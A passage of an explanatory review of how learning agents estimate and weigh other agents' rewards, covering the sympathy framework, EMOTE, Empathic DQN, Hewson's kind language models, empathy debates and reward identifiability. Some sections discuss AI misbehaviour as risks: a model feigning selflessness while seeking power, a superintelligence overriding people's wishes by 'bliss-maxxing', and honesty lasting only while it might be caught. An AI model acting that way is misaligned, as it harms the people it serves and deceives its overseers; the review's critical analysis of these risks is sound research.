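| Step into the ghost's path | 6 | 2 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Keep away | 3 | 7 | −4 ÷ 8 = −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Attack the ghost | 1 | 9 | −8 ÷ 8 = −1 | 0.12 |

Pacman therefore gives most weight to its own reward when a move would leave the ghost much better off, and most weight to the ghost's reward when a move would leave the ghost worse off. Senadeera and colleagues weighted the rewards this way to keep the helper from being too generous. A helper that put a fixed, high weight on the other agent's reward might let a predator eat it, because that would be very good for the predator.

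However, the rule weights the recipient's reward by who ends up ahead, not by how much good an action does, so the more an action benefits the recipient, the less the benefit counts. For example, if an action gives the recipient a reward of 8 and leaves it ahead, with ρ = 0.5, the reward counts for 0.27 × 8 = 2.2. If an action gives it only 4 but leaves it behind, with ρ = −0.5, the reward counts for 0.73 × 4 = 2.9.

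The comparison also depends on the units of the recipient's value function. L rescales the inferred rewards, but the formula for ρ omits L and uses the prediction network's raw scores. If all those scores were 10 points higher after training, the network would predict the same moves, but the recipient would look 10 points better off and the helper would become more selfish. The paper assumes that the two agents' rewards are in a comparable range.

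While it plays, the helper also learns two value functions of its own. The first is for its own reward and provides its side of the comparison in ρ. The second is for the sympathetic reward and guides the helper's actions. Another network predicts the next states used to compute ρ.

### Ghosts and locked doors

Senadeera and colleagues tested the framework in an adversarial game and an assistive one. In the adversarial game, Pacman earns 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, loses 1 for each ordinary step, and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, Pacman can attack the ghost, which earns 50 and sends the ghost back to its starting point. The ghost chases Pacman 80 percent of the time and otherwise moves at random.

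With c = 1, the sympathetic Pacman attacked the ghost less often than a selfish one in mazes of three sizes. It still won at a high rate, and more often than the selfish Pacman. The researchers suggest that always avoiding the ghost is simpler to learn than sometimes avoiding it and sometimes hunting it.

We can see what changed Pacman's behaviour from the values learned in the smallest maze. For an attack, the ghost's inferred reward was −290 after rescaling, and β averaged 0.27. An attack was therefore worth about 0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × (−290) = −198 to the sympathetic Pacman, instead of +50. When the ghost caught Pacman, the ghost's inferred reward was +28 and β averaged 0.86, so the total was 0.86 × (−500) + 0.14 × 28 = −426. The ghost's reward added only about 4 to this total, which was far too little to matter.

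Some of these numbers look wrong. With c = 1 and ρ no higher than 1, β cannot exceed 0.73, so an average β of 0.86 means that ρ was well outside its intended range. Senadeera and colleagues say that ρ stays in that range only if the network that predicts the next states is well trained. The network may have been inaccurate for states in which the ghost catches Pacman.

The ghost's inferred reward for an ordinary step is even stranger. It was −257 in the smallest maze, almost as bad as an attack, and −224 in the next size up, where an attack was only −150. The ambiguity in the scores could explain this. Raising every score by 10 adds 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 to the reward for every move, and lowering every score by 10 subtracts 1, so an arbitrary shift in the scores can change the weight for taking a step.

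In the assistive game, the helper and the recipient each collect pellets of their own colour, and only the helper can open a door. Opening it lowers the helper's reward by 1 and brings it no benefit. In the first layout, the recipient is locked in and cannot reach any pellets. The sympathetic helper opened the door and also finished its own task. In the second layout, only one of the recipient's pellets is behind the door, and the helper opened it somewhat less often.

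The helper opened the door for different reasons in the two layouts. In the first, the inferred reward for the door was +10.8 and β was 0.29, so opening it was worth 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8 = 7.4. In the second, the inferred reward was −2.3 and β was 0.57, so opening it was worth about −1.6. The helper still opened the door because it had inferred a reward of +3.2 for each pellet the recipient ate. The second explanation is more plausible, since a door is useful to the recipient only as a way to reach pellets. A helper that acted on the +10.8 reward would also open doors that led nowhere.

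Constant values of β also gave mixed results. In Pacman, some of them produced a high win rate with little harm. In the assistive game, some helpers with a constant β opened the door more often than the adaptive helper but won less. The main advantage of an adaptive β is therefore that the designer does not have to find a good constant beforehand.

The designer has to choose c instead. At c = 0, β is always 0.5, and at high values a slight difference between the agents pushes β towards 0 or 1. In Pacman, c made little difference as long as it was above 0. In the assistive game, raising c made the helper open the door more often but win less. At c = 5, β for opening the door fell to 0.02 in the first layout and 0.01 in the second, so the helper almost ignored its own reward. In the second layout, the helper had also inferred that the recipient lost 3.3 whenever the helper ate one of its own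 pellets, which discouraged it from finishing its task. Senadeera and colleagues recommend c = 1.

### EMOTE: finding the situation in which the helper would do the same

The sympathy framework learns the recipient's values from scratch, whereas *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2024) estimates them from the helper's own values. It looks for a situation in which the helper would act as the recipient does, and uses the helper's value for that situation as the estimate.

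The 2023 preprint of *EMOTE* by Senadeera, George and colleagues gives an example with two agents, one that likes green pellets and one that likes red. The red-lover has a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, and it moves left. The green-lover would have moved down in that position, but if the pellets swapped colours, it would also move left. The green-lover can therefore use the value it would put on moving left towards a green pellet as its estimate of the value the red-lover puts on moving left towards a red one.

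A neural network called the Imagination Network learns to make such swaps. It takes the recipient's state and produces an altered version, the *empathetic state*. Training minimises

(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the recipient's action) + δ × (difference between the original and altered states)

The first part rewards changes that would lead the helper to act as the recipient did. The second keeps those changes small, so that a wall, for example, is still represented as a wall. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1, and high values worked well. The helper then calculates rewards from its own values for the altered state, using the same rearranged Bellman equation. These rewards are already on roughly the helper's scale, so it does not need L.

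EMOTE allows the helper and the recipient to want different things, even opposing ones, as long as each thing that one values has a counterpart that the other values to a similar degree. In Empathic DQN, by contrast, the helper puts itself in the recipient's place and assumes that both want the same things. EMOTE also differs from the self-referenced rewards that Mohamed and colleagues propose, in which an agent uses its own reward model to judge what happens to another.

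The paper presents the resulting reward as a unique solution, but that uniqueness depends largely on the assumption that the two agents care equally strongly. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to the helper and 2 to the recipient, and both walk to the nearest one. The helper would see behaviour just like its own and infer a value near 10, even though the recipient's moves are also consistent with a value of 2.

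### Comparing the two methods

Senadeera, George and colleagues put EMOTE into the sympathy framework and compared the result with the original framework in four new games. The assistive games, in two layouts, again had a door that the helper opened by stepping on a button. In the adversarial games, the button let the helper harm the recipient for a while. One version of EMOTE altered each square of the recipient's view separately, and the other altered the whole view at once. Another version used hand-coded swaps.

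| Game and measure | Selfish | Original framework | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole view | Hand-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: opened door | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 1: won | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Assistive 2: opened door | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Assistive 2: won | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1: harmed recipient | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
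| Adversarial 1: won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2: harmed recipient | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial 2: won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Many of these rates have margins of ±0.10 to 0.15, so small differences mean little. EMOTE's clearest gains are in Assistive 2, where it opened the door about twice as often as the original framework, and in Adversarial 1, where it did at most about half as much harm. In Adversarial 2, it did about as much harm as the original. Every considerate helper also won far less often there than the selfish one.

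The methods differed more in the rewards they inferred than in their scores. The original framework inferred a strongly positive reward for pressing the button in Assistive 1 and a slightly negative one in Assistive 2, although the recipient was seeking pellets in both. EMOTE inferred similar rewards in the two layouts. In Adversarial 1, the original framework did not infer that being harmed was bad for the recipient, and its helper did nearly as much harm as the selfish one. Both versions of EMOTE inferred a strongly negative reward for being harmed.

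The mistake behind this failure must already have been in the inferred weights, because L multiplies every weight by the same positive number and so cannot change their proportions or turn a negative weight positive. The researchers instead blame the rescaling, because the inferred rewards for taking a step and pressing the button were about ten times larger than the others. Rescaling can leave a small weight with little effect. For example, if the inferred weights are −9 for a step, −0.5 for harm and +0.5 for a pellet, and the helper's own weights add up to 100, the rescaled weights are −90, −5 and +5, and harm hardly counts.

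The hand-coded swaps expressed the researchers' own idea of what corresponds to what, and in the assistive games they produced the inferred rewards closest to the helper's own. But more plausible rewards did not always make the helper more helpful. In Assistive 2, the helper opened the door only 19 percent of the time with the hand-coded swaps, about half as often as with EMOTE.

An advantage of EMOTE is that people can inspect the altered states to see what the helper has assumed. The helper's own pellets usually turned into bare floor, since the recipient had no use for them, and the recipient's pellets changed to the colour of the helper's. The network also learned who was in danger in the adversarial games. When the button was active, so that the helper could harm the recipient, the altered state usually showed it as inactive, which is when the helper itself is vulnerable. In Assistive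 2, the button sometimes turned into one of the helper's pellets, because the recipient moved towards the nearby door much as the helper moves towards food. So EMOTE can also mistake a means of reaching a goal for the goal itself, though here a person could spot the mistake.

### What both methods assume

Both methods assume that the helper can see the recipient's situation and actions, and that the recipient follows a fixed policy and does not adapt to the helper. The second assumption is reasonable for a programmed ghost but less so for Walter. If he notices that the robot fries chips whenever he opens the fridge and sighs, he may start sighing more often, and what the robot learned from his earlier sighs will no longer hold.

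The sympathy framework handles only one recipient. EMOTE can handle more, but it needs a separate Imagination Network for each. In a game with two recipients, the helper weighed the sum of their inferred rewards against its own reward. With the whole-view version, it ate an average of 1.75 of the first recipient's pellets and 1.08 of the second's, while a selfish helper ate 2.38 and 1.66. The two helpers won about equally often. A helper using relative entropy, an older inference method, ate slightly more than the whole-view helper, at 1.90 and 1.26.

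Both methods also need a good match between the two agents' rewards. In the sympathy framework, the same list of events must cover both. In EMOTE, everything the recipient values must have a counterpart among the things the helper values. Senadeera, George and colleagues acknowledge that this match fails when the recipient has more complex goals than the helper, or very different ones, such as exploring when the helper only collects things. Senadeera expects people to have far more features and preferences than an artificial agent. For example, a robot that values only a clean floor and a full battery has no reward that corresponds to Walter's pleasure at seeing his sister.

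## Can an agent use its own reward to judge how others are doing?

EMOTE searches for a situation in which the helper would act as the recipient does. If the two agents are rewarded for the same things, the helper can skip the search and simply estimate how much reward it would get in the recipient's place.

This shortcut also avoids having to interpret behaviour. Suppose Walter slips on an icy step. An observer who assumes that people do what rewards them has to explain why he chose to fall. A robot that has lost reward each time it fell down steps can already tell that the fall is bad. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how the other agent makes decisions, whereas a helper that judges by its own reward doesn't need the other agent to act well. This only works if the other agent's reward resembles the helper's.

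### Trading places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman built an early version, Empathic DQN, in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that learns the value of each action. Empathic DQN trains two of them. The first learns the robot's own values in the usual way. The second chooses the robot's actions, and it learns from a mixture of two prospects. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the robot and the other agent have swapped places, then looks up how much the first network would value being there. The second network trains towards

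β × (own reward + γ × own best value in the next state) + (1 − β) × γ × (own best value in the swapped state)

where β is the selfishness setting.

Suppose β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the robot earns 1 for every step it stays in working order. If it drives straight at a cat, it ends up in a position worth 20, and the cat ends up in a position the robot would value at 2. If it goes round, both positions are worth 18. Driving straight is worth 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 10.4, and going round is worth 0.5 × 17.2 + 0.5 × 16.2 = 16.7, so the robot goes round. A selfish robot would compare only its own returns, 19 and 17.2, and drive straight.

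In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The game ended if the robot was harmed, but continued without the cat if the cat was harmed. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, because the cat was the only danger and removing it made the robot safe. They eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

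In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. A robot with three batteries would therefore gain 0.7 from another, while a human with none would gain 1. Selfish robots hoarded the batteries. The split was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer than the human.

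Both tests relied heavily on the designers, who wrote the place-swapping procedure by hand and chose rewards that carry over from one agent to the other. The robot could also imagine itself in the cat's position even when it couldn't see the cat. The robot and the human valued batteries on the same scale, so the results show that the swap can change a robot's behaviour, but they don't show that its judgements about a real person would be right.

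The researchers acknowledge that many rewards don't carry over. For example, a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. They describe their method as a version of the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." A more cautious helper could follow the silver rule and project only its negative rewards, because bodily harm is bad for nearly everyone. A helper that treats others as they want to be treated would need to combine the swap with a method such as inverse reinforcement learning.

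### Learning what an event is worth

Empathic DQN evaluates the other agent's position. The agents Mohamed and colleagues built in 2026 also evaluate what has just happened to the other agent. During training, each agent receives the others' *transitions* (what an agent observed, what it did, and what it observed next) but not their rewards. It trains a model to predict its own reward from its own transitions, then applies that model to the others' transitions. If eating an apple has earned it a reward of 1, it predicts a reward of 1 for any agent it sees eating an apple.

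An agent that only ever cleans would soon forget what eating is worth, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded transitions and keeps practising on them. It also keeps a running total for every agent, in which older rewards gradually fade. A social preference then turns these totals into a motive. The researchers tried three:

- A *benevolent* agent gains when the others' average total rises.
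- An agent with a *social value orientation* weighs its own total and the others' average in a fixed ratio.
- An *inequity-averse* agent loses when it is behind another agent and also when it is ahead, with a separate weight for each.

Suppose an inequity-averse agent has a total of 5 and its two companions have 2 and 8. If the agent gives a weight of 0.5 to being ahead and 0.1 to being behind, and averages over the two companions, it loses (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 3) ÷ 2 = 0.9.

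Concern for others can enter an agent's learning in two ways. The simpler way is to add it to the agent's reward, so that the agent learns to seek good outcomes for others as it would any other reward. The other way leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the agent learns from its actions. The agent already makes an action more likely if things went better afterwards than it expected. With this change, it also counts whether things went better for the others than it would have expected in their positions.

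The running totals don't include rewards that are about to arrive. An agent that has just cleaned a river, for example, has a low total even though apples will soon grow for it. An optional *look-ahead* corrects this by adding the value that the observing agent would put on being in the cleaner's position.

### Levers, rivers and orchards

The researchers tested these agents in three games in which selfish behaviour leaves everyone worse off. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 reward for pulling a lever. If at least three of the five agents pull it at once, a door opens and each agent standing at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling the lever and two at the door. In Clean Up, five agents earn 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless someone cleans the river, which earns no reward. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share patches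 of apples that regrow only near other apples, so a patch never regrows once all its apples are eaten. Agents can also fire a beam, which makes the shooter lose 1 and the target lose 50.

The table compares selfish agents with agents that could read the others' true rewards and agents that used their own reward models. For the last group, it shows the benevolent version that changes the learning update and the inequity-averse version that changes the reward and uses the look-ahead.

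| Game and measure | Selfish | Benevolent, true rewards | Benevolent, own model | Inequity-averse, true rewards | Inequity-averse, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room: total | −0.3 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Escape Room: poorest agent | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Clean Up: total | 248 | 1,530 | 1,286 | 964 | 1,353 |
| Clean Up: poorest agent | 5 | 0 | 83 | 96 | 252 |
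| Commons Harvest: total | 211 | 657 | 416 | −1,935 | 271 |
| Commons Harvest: poorest agent | 28 | 0.6 | 8.5 | −771 | 0.3 |

In Escape Room, the own-model agents did about as well as those that could read the true rewards. An agent that has left through the door knows that leaving is worth 10, so it can tell how much pulling the lever helps the others. But the same three agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. With a record of who had come out ahead in earlier episodes, all five inequity-averse agents took turns at the door, and the poorest gained 1.3 per episode. The total reward fell to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each started by pulling the lever about 35 percent of the time, so exactly three did so in only 18 percent of episodes.

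In Clean Up, the benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples but split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest agent got nothing. The inequity-averse agents with their own models shared both the apples and the work almost equally. They also produced more than inequity-averse agents that could read the true rewards, but the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead in this comparison, so it doesn't show that the guesses themselves were an advantage. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent that strongly dislikes being ahead stops eating when it sees a cleaner with no apples, whereas an agent that looks ahead credits the cleaner with apples to come.

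Commons Harvest was the hardest game for the own-model agents. Their reward models had to use image features the network had learned for choosing actions, and the large beam penalty dominated what they learned. Benevolent agents still doubled the selfish agents' total and ate their apples about four times later on average. Benevolent agents given the true rewards had an even higher total, but one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. In both benevolent groups, the poorest agent did worse than the poorest selfish one. The highest minimum, 31, came from a control group whose agents took no account of each other.

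The results depended as much on where concern for others entered learning as on the estimates. In Clean Up, benevolent agents that added this concern to their reward produced 1,512 apples and left the poorest agent with nothing, although they judged each other in the same way as the fairer group in the table. Inequity-averse agents, however, needed the concern in their reward. When it was in the learning update instead, they were not penalized for being ahead, and they never escaped in Escape Room. Using the learning update also becomes less effective as the group grows, because each agent's effect on any one companion counts for less in the average. The benevolent version failed completely with twelve agents in Escape Room.

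The researchers then limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window. The agents' estimates of others' rewards still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, but inequity-averse agents without memory stopped producing any apples in Clean Up. They failed because the look-ahead had to value another agent's position from a view of an unfamiliar part of the map. Agents with true rewards and a look-ahead failed in the same way. An agent can therefore recognize that another agent has eaten an apple but badly misjudge how well placed that agent is to get more.

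### When agents value things differently

All of these agents earned the same reward for the same event. Mohamed and colleagues changed this in Clean Up by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the other three. An agent using its own model then misjudges some of the others, because it values every apple at what the apple would be worth to itself.

The own-model agents still shared better than agents that could read the true rewards. With benevolent agents, the poorest received 101, compared with 1 for those that read the true rewards. With inequity-averse agents, the poorest received 224, compared with 117. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they ended up with about twice the reward.

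This is weaker support for the shortcut than it seems, because even agents that could read the true rewards didn't give more apples to those who valued them more. There was therefore no such behaviour for mistaken estimates to disrupt. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show whether judging others by one's own values would mislead an agent that otherwise responded to differences in how much others value apples.

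The difference was also mild, since every agent wanted apples. As with EMOTE, an agent can't use its own reward to judge how others value things it has never found rewarding. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward and correct it by watching what others do, but this would require the inference that the shortcut avoids.

### Hewson's proposal for kind language models

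A language model can put itself in someone else's place by swapping the names in a conversation. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes giving such models *kindness*, defined as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward. Companies already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to produce answers that people approve of, but Hewson worries that this shapes only outward behaviour. If a model also had a drive such as curiosity or empowerment, it might learn to look selfless while pursuing power.

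The objective is to choose the action that maximises

expected reward of the other person's next action, given the situation it leaves them in

The model knows neither the person's reward function nor their policy, so Hewson assumes that both resemble its own. In a conversation, the state is all the messages so far and the action is the next message. One round of the algorithm, called Naive Kindness, runs as follows:

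1. The model writes a reply to the person.
2. It adds this reply to the conversation, which is now the state the person faces.
3. It writes the message that it expects the person to send next.
4. It swaps the name labels, so that the person's messages appear to be its own.
5. It trains on the reward it would have received in the person's position.

That reward combines an RLHF score for the predicted message with any intrinsic reward, such as one for curiosity.

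Suppose Walter writes that he has burnt the stew, and the model tells him how to rescue it. The model then predicts his reply and scores it as if the model had written it. But an RLHF score measures whether people would approve of a message from a chatbot. The model therefore gets a low score if Walter replies "fine, whatever" and enjoys a good dinner, and a high score if he replies with a courteous, informative paragraph about stews, whether or not he has eaten. Even if the model predicts his words perfectly, the score may be a poor measure of how he is doing.

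Hewson acknowledges that the model has to assume people want what it wants, "which will be far from the truth", and that RLHF probably makes it worse at taking another person's perspective. The objective also covers only the person in the conversation, so if that person asks for help with something unkind to somebody else, it does not protect the third party.

*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) widens the objective to the rewards of "all known individuals" and proposes a three-part network meant to make the predictions more reliable. A prediction module learns only to predict text, a behaviour module learns from reward to choose the model's own messages, and a perception module serves both. Keeping prediction separate from reward should prevent the model from predicting whatever reaction would bring it the most reward. In the algorithm,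 now called Empathetic Kindness, the model again writes a reply, predicts the other person's response, and trains the behaviour module on that person's predicted reward.

The paper calls inferring other people's reward functions crucial but offers no worked-out method for doing so, though it suggests that inverse reinforcement learning might supply one. Neither paper reports an experiment. Hewson adds that existing language models cannot run the second design, that the design has no proof of safety, and that a model less bound by its prompts would need new guardrails.

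### Does understanding others lead to caring about them?

In all these designs, someone decided that the other agent's estimated reward should count. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a learner may come to care about others without anyone deciding that it should. In Millidge's account, an animal receives simple reward signals, such as pain or the taste of food, but represents the world in great detail. It cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model that generalises from the situations it has been in. Storing "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" as unrelated ideas would be wasteful, so the brain represents them in similar ways. The reward model has learned that the first is bad, so it treats the second as somewhat bad too.

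On this view, empathy begins as a useful mistake. It should be stronger towards those who resemble us and widespread among mammals. Millidge points to rats that refuse to pull a lever for food when doing so also shocks another rat. An AI that learns its reward model in the same way might develop some concern for people if it represents their experiences much as it represents its own, though being able to model other minds would not be enough.

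Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like learning safe, gave the example of chocolate in a comment on Millidge's post. A child who sees someone else eating chocolate may at first expect a reward. When no chocolate arrives, the child's brain corrects the prediction. For example, if the brain initially predicts a reward of 0.8 from seeing a friend eat chocolate, and each disappointment halves the prediction, it falls to 0.025 after five sightings.

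*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) illustrates the argument with tofu and feta. They look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, but nobody goes on liking feta just because they like tofu, since one bite is enough to tell them apart. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are even easier to tell apart, because only the first makes me feel full. Byrnes grants that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, and that the same brain cells may represent tofu whoever is eating it. He accepts that this overlap can last, but he distinguishes sharing an idea from sharing a motive, and he expects the shared motive to disappear quickly.

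A reader of Byrnes's post suggested an exception for young animals. If they depend on those around them, others' well-being does predict their own, so there is no error to correct. Byrnes answered that people drop plenty of childhood habits once their circumstances change, and that this one should disappear too when a child becomes independent.

Millidge conceded much of the point in the same discussion. He agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and noted that people become desensitised to what they see often. He suggested that the brain may use the spillover as a raw signal and then supply real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. For AI, he now presented the spillover as something designers could build on rather than a solution.

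Both positions therefore require some mechanism that stops the learner from correcting its mistake. An evolved mechanism would also explain the rats' behavior, so the rats don't settle the matter. Byrnes has the better argument about a learner that keeps updating on its own rewards. But his objection doesn't apply to the agents that Mohamed and colleagues built, because those agents train their reward models only on their own transitions and never learn that another agent's apple earned them nothing. The designers also put the models' estimates into the learning rule by hand.

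*Self-other overlap* training, which Carauleanu and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to create the similarity deliberately by making a network's internal activity more alike when it processes situations involving itself and situations involving others. Hewson counts this among the few approaches to altruism that could scale up without human supervision. Because the training directly counteracts the separation that Byrnes expects, a network could not simply learn to undo the overlap while the training continued. But the network would still have to distinguish its own situation from someone else's. Byrnes's distinction between a shared idea and a shared motive also applies, because similar internal activity doesn't guarantee that the network will act for the other person's benefit.

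### Sympathy reward and its failures

Byrnes (2025) proposes in *Social drives 1* that the human brain produces a real reward signal when we believe a friend is happy, and a real punishment signal when we believe a friend is suffering. He calls this *sympathy reward*. It would persist through learning because the predicted reward actually arrives.

Byrnes compares concern for others to a fear of spiders. Evolution could build a detector for a spider we can see, but not for one we merely know is behind the sofa. If only the visible spider caused punishment, we would learn to feel better by closing our eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain generalises before it issues the reward, so the thought of a spider also triggers real punishment. In the same way, we can feel bad about a friend in hospital without being in the room. This is a hypothesis about neural circuits, and Byrnes doubts that psychological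 experiments could settle it.

Sympathy reward gives us a reason to relieve a friend's suffering, but also an equally good reason not to notice it. We can look away, think of the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person, decide that they don't matter much, or persuade ourselves that they are doing fine. Empathic DQN couldn't do this, because its program always supplied the view from the cat's position. A household robot that decides where to point its camera could avoid the punishment by staying out of Walter's bedroom when he is ill.

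Byrnes describes several other failures:

- Sympathy can settle on the wrong things, such as teddy bears.
- It can lead us to give others what we would like ourselves.
- It can favour the person in front of us over someone else, or over that same person's future.
- People can exploit it by pretending to suffer.
- It gives us some reason to override people's wishes, for example by slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink.

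The last of these becomes much more serious in a powerful machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) argues that sympathy reward alone would produce "ruthless bliss-maxxing", in which a superintelligent AI might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

Byrnes thinks a second signal, *approval reward*, holds people back from anything similar. It makes us feel pleasure when someone we like thinks well of us and pain when they think badly of us. Over time, it makes us proud of being honest and of respecting what others want. Byrnes would like an AI to have both signals. The AI would need internal concepts for human emotions, which programmers might find and label after it had watched a great deal of video, and some reward for paying attention to people at all.

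Nobody has built such an AI, and Byrnes is unsure that it would be safe. He worries that people may be honest partly because they might get caught, and that a superintelligence could become certain that it won't be. He also worries that sympathy reward could be too weak to have any effect or so strong that it overwhelms everything else. He reasons that some range in between should work, but does not know where it lies.

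## How much does behaviour reveal about reward?

Many helpers learn what their recipient finds rewarding by watching its behaviour. Suppose Walter's robot could watch him indefinitely and learned his exact policy, that is, how likely he is to take each action in every situation. For simplicity, suppose also that he lives alone and has nobody else to please. Would the robot then know his reward function?

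A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would rule out every other candidate. Walter's reward function is not identifiable from his behaviour. Some of this ambiguity can be harmless, depending on how the robot uses the reward function it infers.

### Many rewards fit one policy

The simplest alternative to Walter's real reward function gives 0 to everything. It fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), used the term *degeneracy* for the existence of many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. They suggested choosing the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This rules out the all-zero reward, but a person's real reward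 function may not be the one that separates them best.

Rescaling the rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this kind of ambiguity as superficial, which is fair if the robot serves only Walter. But a robot that weighs his rewards against another person's needs to know their scale. Walter's mistakes give some evidence of it, because he should make fewer when more is at stake. However, a careful man who cares little about dinner can behave exactly like a careless man who cares a lot, so the robot would also need to know how careless Walter is.

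A less obvious rival comes from *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number Φ for each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This amounts to giving Walter extra reward when he enters a state and taking it back when he leaves, so the extra rewards cancel over a complete route.

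Suppose Walter can be on the sofa, in the kitchen or fed, and being fed ends the task. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the other two states.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| On the sofa: order a takeaway | 4 | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 |
| On the sofa: go to the kitchen | −1 | −1 + 9 − 0 = 8 |
| In the kitchen: cook a stew | 6 | 6 + 0 − 10 = −4 |
| In the kitchen: make toast | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

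With the true rewards, going to the kitchen and cooking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. With the shaped rewards, it is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−4) = 4.4. In both cases, the takeaway is worth 4 and, once Walter is in the kitchen, the stew is worth 5 more than toast. He would therefore behave identically under either set of rewards, even if he sometimes chose the worse option, although the shaped rewards imply that he loves walking into his kitchen and hates his dinner.

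More footage of Walter would not let the robot identify his exact rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in general, behaviour in one environment identifies rewards for states and actions only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the freedom this leaves. The robot can assume any future value for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and Walter's policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour leaves rewards unconstrained wherever the observed agent never goes.

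### When the ambiguity matters

The robot may not need a unique answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes that data are good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits them gives the same result for that purpose. The data on Walter pass this test if the robot is only planning his usual dinners, because he should cook under either column of the table.

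*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this more generally for *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which choose better actions more often according to a fixed formula. Every reward function that fits such an agent's policy ranks all possible policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

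An agent that never makes a mistake reveals less about its rewards than one that sometimes does. If Walter always picks chips over soup and mackerel, the robot knows to serve him chips, but not whether he would prefer soup or mackerel if there were no chips.

People often infer rewards because they expect the environment to change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been so high for so long that past data are little help in predicting how drivers would respond to lower ones. Economists inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A helper faces a similar task, because its help changes the recipient's situation.

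Suppose the robot has learned the shaped rewards and the kitchen door is now locked, so Walter stays on the sofa side whenever he tries to go through. The robot has only seen him succeed, so it can't tell that the reward of 8 depends on reaching the kitchen. If it assigns him 8 for each attempt, rattling the handle forever is worth 8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 80, and the takeaway is worth only 4. Under his true rewards, rattling the handle forever is worth −10.

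Two rewards that fit the same behaviour can give very different values after even a slight change in circumstances. Suppose a takeaway arrives hot half the time, and Walter gets a reward of 6 from a hot one and 2 from a cold one. His decision to order depends only on the average, 4. A reward of −1,000 for hot food and 1,008 for cold food has the same average, so it fits his behaviour equally well. If a new courier delivers hot food 51 percent of the time, Walter's true average rises to 4.04, but the average under the other reward falls to about −16.

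Skalse and Abate prove that the data cannot guarantee a good result if the environment's dynamics change in even one state. Some of the candidate reward functions that fit the old data are then 1 apart in the new environment, the maximum on their 0 to 1 scale of how differently reward functions rank policies. The same happens if the discount factor changes, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5, Walter's true rewards favour the takeaway, 4 to 2, but the shaped rewards favour cooking, 6 to 4.

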